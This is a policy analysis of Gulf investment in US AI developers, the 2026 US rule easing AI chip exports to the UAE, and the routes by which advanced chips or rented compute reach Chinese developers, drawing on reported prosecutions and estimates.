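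xAI relied on Gulf investors more heavily. They joined at least three of its rounds, and Humain alone supplied 15% of the last one before the merger. If any of the three developers had to worry about offending a Gulf shareholder, it was probably xAI in 2025. It now belongs to a much larger listed company with other sources of cash.

Gulf investors can also combine a share purchase with a construction project at home. In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced their Saudi data centre and a plan to offer Grok across the kingdom. Within about two months, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI. Wamda's *HUMAIN takes significant minority stake in xAI through $3 billion Series E* (2026) described the investment as building on that partnership. Neither company has published a contract that makes one deal depend on the other, but xAI had an obvious reason to please a partner that was about to invest so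 much.

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI, and G42, which is building Stargate UAE, so he wouldn't need a written condition to link the investment to the data centre. Anthropic has taken money from MGX and Qatar but has not announced a data centre in the UAE or Qatar. The new compute deals it listed in May 2026 were with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX.

The developers and their Gulf shareholders might also lobby together for chip approvals, since OpenAI and xAI cannot use Gulf data centres that have no chips. There is little public evidence that they do, although much lobbying happens in private. In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased its rules for G42 and for several American companies operating in the UAE, and promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) lists OpenAI,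 xAI, Apple, Google and Meta among the American companies, but not Anthropic, which has also taken MGX's money. The change therefore looks more like help for companies with projects in the UAE than a reward for developers that accepted MGX's investment.

### How the developers justify it

Anthropic once refused money from Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He wrote that he really wished Anthropic weren't in this position, The American Bazaar reported. He admitted that accepting the money would probably enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside", but he thought a company would struggle to operate on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our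 success".

Amodei had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He tried to reconcile this with seeking Gulf investment by limiting Anthropic to narrow, purely financial deals that gave investors little leverage over its technology. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion in capital to offer, and argued that refusing it would make it harder to stay at the frontier of AI, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*.

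The public details of the Gulf stakes fit the narrow deals Amodei described. His case that Anthropic needed the money looks weaker, because the company had spent so little of its capital by October 2026. But he could not have known in 2025 how easily Anthropic would raise money a year later, and a large cash reserve probably helped it sign enormous compute contracts. The memo also does not resolve his main ethical worry, because a purely financial stake still enriches the governments that own it. MGX has made $20 billion on paper.

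OpenAI made a more positive case when it launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, saying it wanted to help other nations build on "democratic" AI as an alternative to authoritarian versions. It also has a commercial motive. OpenAI (2026) called lasting access to compute its strategic advantage when it announced its March 2026 funding round, and the UAE has money, land and power for data centres.

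It is hard to call the UAE "democratic" because its hereditary rulers allow no political parties. OpenAI's argument works better as the claim that it is safer for an authoritarian government to use American models, run under American rules, than Chinese ones. That depends on what the government can do with the models and whether China could have supplied it instead. Owning shares in OpenAI does not obviously change either factor.

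### The $1.4 trillion pledge

In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Its foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule, TNW reported.

Stakes in AI developers can make up only a small part of this pledge. MGX planned in early 2026 to invest up to $10 billion a year, which would be about 7% of the pledge's yearly average even if it spent everything in America. Qatar has made a similar pledge of $500 billion, and its fund's stakes in Anthropic and xAI were among the early steps towards meeting it, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025). The fund held $524 billion at the time, so it will need new money or a long time to meet the pledge.

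For a Gulf government, buying shares in an American developer can be both a good investment and a diplomatic gesture. The United States gains little from the purchase if other investors would have made it. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as the company had for sale, so someone else would have bought MGX's portion. Under test 4 (whether a partnership reduces US bargaining power), Washington should give little in return for such investments. Emirati money is worth much more to the United States when it funds a power plant or data centre that nobody else would finance.

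### World Liberty Financial

More seriously, critics allege that Emirati money reached the president's family and influenced policy. In September 2024 Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and Witkoff's sons. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly signed a deal to buy 49% of the company for about $500 million. The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, a company linked to him.

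The UAE's national security adviser acquired nearly half of World Liberty, a company belonging to the president's family, while G42, the firm he chaired, was trying to get chips whose export only the president's officials could approve. Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board.

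MGX also helped World Liberty through its purchase of a $2 billion stake in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would pay for the stake with USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives for the tokens and keeps the interest. MGX got Binance shares for its $2 billion, but World Liberty could earn interest on that money for as long as Binance held the tokens. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

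Democratic minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee list ten policy actions since then that benefited the UAE, and say these actions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Several concern chips or AI investment, including the Cerebras clearance, the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the agreement on 500,000 chips a year, and the 35,000 chips for G42. Others include an arms sale, a pardon for Binance's founder, and MGX's 15% stake in TikTok's American business.

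The Senate Democrats' case rests largely on timing, and some of their examples are weak. Scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule lifted quotas on about 120 countries, not only the UAE. When Commerce approved 35,000 chips for G42, it approved the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain, and the senators do not allege that Saudi Arabia bought into World Liberty. Decisions that favoured only the UAE would be better evidence, if anyone could show that officials would have decided differently without the payments.

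The administration denies any exchange. Democrats raised the 49% purchase at a congressional hearing in February 2026. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, rejected the suggestion of a link, TNW reported, arguing that Washington wants to sell AI chips abroad and that the UAE could therefore have got them anyway. That reasonably explains why the US would sell chips to the UAE at all, but not why the UAE got the terms it did, and an official's account of policy is not enough to establish what influenced the president.

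In July 2026 Senate Democrats called for hearings into whether the investments had affected decisions on chips and arms. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the new export rule "corrupt" and, citing Trump's financial disclosure, said he had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty deal. ChinaTechNews, carrying a CNBC report, found no evidence in the rule that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty had influenced the Commerce Department. No one involved has been found to have acted improperly.

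## How did the UAE gain licence-free access to AI chips?

The UAE gained licence-free access to advanced AI chips through a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, fourteen months after the US and UAE governments agreed to cooperate on AI. The rule covers only UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and eight American companies. Everyone else in the UAE still needs an export licence. The two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud business Core42, will lose their access on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

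### From the May 2025 framework to the first chips

Shortly before President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, his officials were considering letting the UAE buy more than a million of Nvidia's leading chips, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune published as *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear what security conditions the officials would attach. Some people at the Pentagon doubted that G42 would ever break with China completely, although it had already agreed to give up its Huawei equipment.

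During the visit the two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The four-paragraph official text, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, promises a 1-gigawatt data centre as part of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, "robust US security standards", and an easier route for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. A joint working group was to start within 30 days. The text does not specify a number of chips.

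Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* attributes the figure of 500,000 chips a year to unnamed sources. A Wall Street Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *How AI Capital Flows to U.A.E* supports the reported one-fifth share for G42, or roughly 100,000 chips a year. At about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, each year's 500,000 chips would need about 1.15 gigawatts, so the UAE could have filled the campus in four or five years.

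The White House said that in return the UAE would pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It would also bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States and protect American technology from diversion.

The framework did not change the export rules. The UAE remained in country group D:4, so chip shipments there still needed a licence, and BIS was slow to grant them. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's executives travelled to Washington repeatedly in 2025 to press Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Meanwhile, G42 was building computing capacity in the United States, where it needed no export licence, and courting other American chip makers such as AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm.

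In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of the company's reported yearly share. Commerce reportedly did so only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting requirements, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Because G42 needed the next licence, the UAE had a reason to keep its promises.

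In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. When the joint working group met in March, the United States again promised access to chips, "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips under the partnership arrived in May, a year after the framework, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). Neither government has said how many chips it contained. When BIS changed the rules two months after the shipment, G42 had received only this first batch.

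By then the war with Iran had given the UAE a new argument. Tahnoon and other officials approached the White House directly after the fighting began, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. They pointed to India and asked for the benefits it had received after the United States named it a major defence partner in 2016, including better trade treatment. The UAE had received the same title in September 2024, when only India held it. But the title gives no export permission by itself, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

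### The reasons BIS gave

BIS published the new rule in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and with decades of help against Iran's allies in the region. It described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a source of more than $1 trillion of investment. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its data centres with investment in American ones.

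These are mostly reasons to reward the UAE or trade with it, and they are weak evidence that chips will be safe there. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a great partner in the war "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". Two reasons do concern security. The UAE has built its own system of trade controls, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. BIS also acknowledged the danger, saying it works with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling networks from exploiting the country's ports and new status.

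Critics suspect that the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial also played a part, which the White House denies.

BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment, as the 2018 export control law allows, and classed it as "not significant". It expected to receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving $950. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars. Both estimates could be right, because BIS counted only the cost of the paperwork, and a single application can cover thousands of chips.

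### What the rule changed

BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) and into A:5, the most favoured group. The UAE is an unusual member of A:5. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the country belongs to none of the four traditional international export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their controls on weapons and the goods used to make them.

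Much of the change is unrelated to AI. Since July, for example, American companies have been able to use the exception for temporary exports to show drones subject to missile-technology controls at Emirati trade fairs. They can also support the UAE's drone programmes more freely.

The move to A:5 would normally have freed every Emirati buyer from the licence requirement for chips, so BIS kept a special requirement for the UAE. For the most powerful chips, it relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not yet been repealed, as the law firm Covington explained. For less powerful chips, BIS added the UAE to the requirement by name. Unapproved buyers in the UAE still need a licence even though the rule is now gone.

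The exemption is for approved entities, which BIS lists in a supplement to the regulations. The final recipient of the chips and everyone who will use them must be on the list. G42 therefore cannot take delivery of a server for an unapproved company that plans to run it.

The first part of the list covers government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. Their approval has no end date, but it excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and recipients of government grants. This exclusion matters because the UAE state owns many large companies. G42 could not have relied on its ties to the ruling family, so it needed its own entry.

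That entry covers G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42. They may receive AI chips without a licence, but the rule gives them no other privileges.

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also approved their subsidiaries, and set no end date. Like the government agencies, the companies can use an exception called the Strategic Trade Authorization. It lets approved recipients obtain many other sensitive goods without individual licences if the parties meet its conditions and keep records. BIS expects the companies to use it for equipment such as thermal cameras for data-centre security.

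The Strategic Trade Authorization could also affect investment in the United States. Some foreign investors must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States before buying into American companies that make critical technology. Morgan Lewis thinks the UAE government may now be exempt from this requirement in some cases because it qualifies for the authorisation. G42 and MGX do not qualify.

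Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) noted that the rule sets no limit on quantity. It includes neither the 500,000 chips a year in the earlier reports nor the one-fifth share for G42. The two governments may still have a private understanding, but the published rule would let G42 buy as many chips as Nvidia was willing to sell it.

Each MGX transaction still needs a licence, because BIS did not approve the company. BIS said instead that it "intends to favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE that involve MGX. The law firm Steptoe listed this among the traps for exporters, since a seller could easily mistake the promise for an exemption.

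Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five days. Commerce need not consult the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help to review chip licences. It could still do so, but some of the strongest doubts about G42 had come from the Pentagon, and the new process makes such doubts easier to bypass. Each decision also matters more than a licensing decision, because a place on the list covers any number of chips rather than particular exports.

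Approval does not override the rules about who will use the chips and for what. The headquarters rule still covers firms with a Chinese parent. A seller also needs a licence if it knows that a buyer will use the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese company, and that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Knowing includes being aware of a "high probability" of such use, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

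The rule exempts only recipients that BIS has approved by name. Exports to most companies in the UAE still need a licence, which is why Squire Patton Boggs complained that the press had overstated the rule. But the approved recipients include the country's main builder of AI data centres and several of the largest American cloud companies, so most of the chips bound for the planned campus could arrive without a licence.

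### One server rack, four recipients

Suppose a seller ships several identical server racks, each holding 72 GB300 chips, to different recipients in the UAE. Each recipient will use its rack for its own work.

| Recipient | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's subsidiary | No | BIS approved Amazon and its subsidiaries, with no end date |
| G42, before 6 April 2027 | No | BIS approved G42 by name |
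| G42, after 6 April 2027 | Yes, unless BIS extends or renews the approval | The approval expires automatically |
| A state-owned firm that is not on the list | Yes | The approval for government agencies does not cover companies that the state owns |
| A Chinese company's branch in Dubai | Yes | The branch is not on the list, and the headquarters rule applies to it |

The state-owned firm could solve its problem by applying to join the list, but the headquarters rule would still require a licence for sales to the Chinese branch, even if BIS approved the branch as a buyer.

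Moving a rack afterwards can require a new licence. If G42 sold its rack to the state-owned firm across the street, it would need a licence because the sale would be a transfer within the country to an unapproved user. Renting out the rack's computing power over a network is not such a transfer, because the rack stays where it is.

The rule does not require G42 to return racks it received before April 2027, so the company has good reason to take delivery of as many as it can before then. Nvidia's supply and the capacity of G42's own buildings will limit the number. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE can power about 87,000 chips at 2.3 kilowatts each.

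### Why Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Amazon would need a licence to send the same rack to its subsidiary in Riyadh, because Saudi Arabia is still in D:4 and BIS has no list of approved entities there. Amazon's plan for up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh therefore depends on licences that it would no longer need in Abu Dhabi.

Only eight months before the July rule, the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. BIS has not published any comparison showing that Emirati security is better than Saudi security. The reasons it gave for favouring the UAE were largely military and commercial, so the Saudi government could reasonably conclude that it should offer Washington more in both areas.

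Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for similar treatment, and doubts that the United States can keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template. If it does, the United States could have several national lists of approved buyers and would review far fewer individual shipments to the region.

The UAE's legal advantage may not bring it many more data centres while the war lasts. Just Security estimates that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, even under fairly mild assumptions: a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year.

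### What G42 must do by April 2027

In the introduction to the rule, BIS explained that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS did not define "U.S. company".

The binding text ends both approvals automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and has no nationality condition. Even if G42 became American, BIS would still have to issue a notice or add the new company to the list. BIS could also extend G42's approval if the company remained Emirati. Since the commerce secretary must decide applications within 30 days, G42 could apply early in 2027 and hope to carry on unchanged. The deadline puts pressure on G42, but the administration can waive it at any time.

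UAE officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mostly by American investors, according to the Wall Street Journal. G42's statement on the rule promised "rigorous safeguards" but did not mention a change of ownership. Bloomberg reported that G42 executives were holding exploratory talks by September 2026. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States, TNW relayed.

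Those two options could have very different results. A new American parent company could have the same Emirati owners as G42 has today, and Sheikh Tahnoon could still run it. But it would be easier for US courts and regulators to reach, and the export rules that restrict what American companies may do for Chinese military users would apply to it directly.

An American majority shareholder could replace G42's management, at least if its shares carried normal voting rights. G42 would be "mostly owned by US investors" whether the buyer was a cloud company or a group of investment funds, but the two might use their control very differently. A cloud company with its own export business to protect would have strong reasons to police G42's customers. Funds holding 51% between them might keep Tahnoon as chairman and care mainly about returns.

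A buyer may also be hard to find. An American company would take control of a business whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and which is building data centres within range of Iranian missiles. TNW expects such a sale to attract scrutiny in both Washington and Abu Dhabi. Neither Microsoft nor Silver Lake, G42's existing American investors, has said it wants a majority stake.

### Looser control, or control through ownership?

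Critics think the rule loosens control. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that Commerce attached to earlier shipments, and that the UAE made no new security commitments in return. Chris McGuire, who led chip export control policy in the Biden White House, called the UAE "a back door for China" after the change. He also argued that the rule would worsen the chip shortage and slow AI development in the United States.

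McGuire's point about the shortage is strongest for the chips G42 keeps for itself, because when OpenAI or Microsoft uses chips in Abu Dhabi, an American company still gets the compute. The rule is supposed to give the UAE its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it has no cap or queue to guarantee this.

The "back door" is partly that Chinese companies could rent computing power in Emirati data centres. Just Security pointed out that the limits on Chinese use of these data centres had been conditions in export licences, so new shipments to approved buyers are not subject to those limits. BIS has since closed some of this gap with its November 2026 rule, which limits renting compute to Chinese-owned companies.

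TNW instead argues that export control used to depend on where chips went and is coming to depend on who owns the company that holds them. Parts of the rule fit this idea. American companies got permanent approval, while Emirati companies got nine months. BIS also vets each commercial buyer by name, though it normally trusts companies in A:5 countries because of where they are. If G42 ends up with an American owner that can fire its managers and could be prosecuted at home, the United States might have more influence over how G42 uses its chips than it had through licences.

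The treatment of the Emirati government does not fit this pattern, however. Its agencies and armed forces can receive unlimited AI chips indefinitely, though they are not expected to become American companies. BIS dropped the licence requirement for these buyers without gaining any control through ownership.

G42 stopped needing licences in July 2026, but its ownership has not changed and may never change. Until it does, the United States has to rely on the end-use rules, the BIS officer in the UAE, G42's voluntary monitoring system and the threat of letting the approval lapse. The critics' account is therefore more accurate for now. TNW's account describes what the administration may be aiming for, and a sale to a strong American owner would make it much more convincing.

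The partnership fails test 2 on either view, because the July rule narrows what the law covers and BIS described the change as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework.

Test 4, whether the partnership reduces US bargaining power, is a closer call. The United States gave up its say over each G42 shipment, and the matching investments offered in return were ones the UAE had already promised a year earlier. Rewarding the UAE's help in the war may encourage other governments to help, but it does not oblige the UAE to do more. The expiry date gives Washington one more chance to demand something, such as a real change of control or binding limits on G42's customers. If BIS then gives G42 the same open-ended approval as Amazon, it will have no further renewal to bargain over. It could still take G42 off the list, but that would mean openly punishing a wartime partner.

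## Can chips or computing power in the Gulf reach Chinese developers?

They could, but there is no public evidence that a large Gulf data centre has supplied chips or compute to a Chinese developer. Most of the documented cases are in Southeast Asia. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because the Gulf had few advanced AI chips until recently. The best estimates of chip smuggling end in 2025, before G42's first shipment under the US–UAE partnership arrived in May 2026.

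Chinese developers can get American compute in three ways besides BIS-licensed sales to China. Smugglers can carry chips into China (diversion), a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can buy chips and keep them abroad, or a Chinese company can rent chips (remote access). Diversion has been illegal throughout, while renting was almost entirely legal until November 2026.

### Diversion

Sending advanced AI chips to China without a licence breaks US law, whichever country they are sent from, so smugglers hide the destination. Typically, a company in a country that can receive the chips orders servers, declares that it will use them itself, and then passes them to brokers, who ship them on. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the process into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls,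 leaving port, and passing through another country. It concludes that people probably underestimate how common smuggling is, partly because they don't realise how many tactics smugglers use.

Chip makers see only the start of this chain. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the leaks probably came from his company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

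In the largest prosecution so far, the US government charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. It also alleges that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

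The defendants also allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work, in the warehouses where the buyer claimed to be storing its purchases. Some were for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Later, before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies.

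On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They accuse him of using his companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and for customers in China. Some customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, and one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Super Micro co-founder is awaiting trial, and Shao and another defendant are at large.

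### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The most thorough estimate of chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. It puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips in computing power. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and about as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

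Epoch estimated the total in two ways. One method started with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that number because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

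The other method started inside China, where dealers sell the chips fairly openly. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave about 700,000. Both methods depend heavily on guesses. For example, the true total could be close to the reported total if authorities and journalists detect most smuggling, but it would be far higher if they detect a tenth of it.

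Earlier estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

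The new indictment also suggests that Epoch may have counted some chips twice, which would make its total too high. The Super Micro case and Megaspeed's missing chips make up nearly 90% of the smuggling that Epoch could tie to particular cases. In April 2026, Epoch thought they involved different companies, but prosecutors now say that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers. The chips may still be separate, since Megaspeed reportedly bought the missing ones from other suppliers.

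Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

### Has any of this involved the Gulf?

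None of the main cases involves a large Gulf data centre. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, but C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. US authorities have also arrested a California company owner, accusing him of smuggling $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

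Chips would be hard to smuggle out of a working site such as Stargate UAE. A GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne, connects to the building's power and liquid cooling, and draws about 165 kilowatts. Removing one would cut power use and take the rack off the network, and the tenant paying for it would probably complain. A dummy server can fool an inspector in a warehouse, where servers aren't expected to be running, but it couldn't do the tenant's computing.

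Chips can still be smuggled out of data centres. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly trained models on thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had shipped to China from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If a data centre's owner is dishonest, the chips are protected only if someone else checks that they are still there. OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run the machines at Stargate UAE, so chips could be stolen there only if the two companies missed the theft or took part in it.

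Chips are easier to divert before they are installed. If G42 stocks up before its licence-free access lapses, any chips it cannot yet power would sit in storage, where they would be almost as easy to divert as the servers in the Super Micro case. Smaller Emirati traders may be a bigger risk than G42, since the UAE has busy ports that BIS worries about. Most of these traders still need a licence, but a smuggler could lie to get one or ship chips through Dubai without one.

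Smuggling chips is also becoming more lucrative. By November 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost as much as $2.8 million on the black market, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

### Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries

A Chinese company can get chips without smuggling by having a foreign subsidiary buy them and use them abroad. Since November 2023, the headquarters rule has required a licence for such sales. But for about a year after May 2025, some sellers and lawyers were unsure whether BIS was still enforcing the rule for the most powerful chips.

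The confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, moved the headquarters requirement for those chips from its original place in the regulations into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, it was unclear whether the headquarters requirement still applied. A Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia could then argue that it no longer needed a licence, because the chip rules had not covered Malaysia before 2025.

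In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. The requirement had also become stricter when it moved. Under the 2023 wording, a seller broke the rule only if it knew that the buyer had a Chinese parent. Under the later wording, a seller can be liable even if it did not know, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

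However, BIS was lenient about chips already in use. Its guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing them, "until further notice". Normally, a company can break the law by using goods it knows were exported illegally. The exemption avoided suddenly shutting down data centres whose owners might have misunderstood the rules, but it also meant that chips Chinese subsidiaries had already bought could probably keep running.

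It is unclear how many chips they bought. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relayed a single source's claim to the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called the loophole "a HUGE problem". If the chips were mostly Blackwells, 300,000 of them would provide more compute than Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

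That claim needs better evidence. It came from one unnamed source, and Tom's Hardware describes the purchases sometimes as chips and sometimes as servers, which usually hold several chips each. Tom's Hardware also suggested that subsidiaries' purchases could help explain a 366% rise in Malaysia's chip shipments. But American cloud companies were also building data centres there, as were local firms that rented to Chinese customers. Chinese companies usually leased from data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Some subsidiaries probably bought chips, but there is little reason to think they bought hundreds of thousands.

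The Gulf was an unlikely place to exploit this confusion, because buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed a licence whatever their parent company. A Chinese company's branch in Dubai therefore could not argue, as one in Kuala Lumpur could, that it didn't need a licence.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, BIS did not treat renting out chips as an export, since the chips stay in place and only data crosses the border. A Chinese company had to avoid sanctioned parties and prohibited military uses, but it could otherwise rent chips that it could not buy.

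Chinese developers could even rent computing power inside the United States. The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented some of Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use there. But *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) suggests that Chinese companies probably prefer other countries, because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

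Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad on a large scale. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia by late 2025, two people told the Financial Times. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models there, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The table lists the rentals for which reporters or analysts have given chip counts.

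| Chinese customer | Provider and location | Chips | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | In use in 2025 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | Deal worth $1.2 billion, December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Planned in March 2026 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | In use |
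| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | Planned in December 2026 |

The first two cases come from Tan. The largest case was still mostly a plan when w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reported it, citing the Wall Street Journal. Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million of hardware, compared with the $2.5 billion in the headline.

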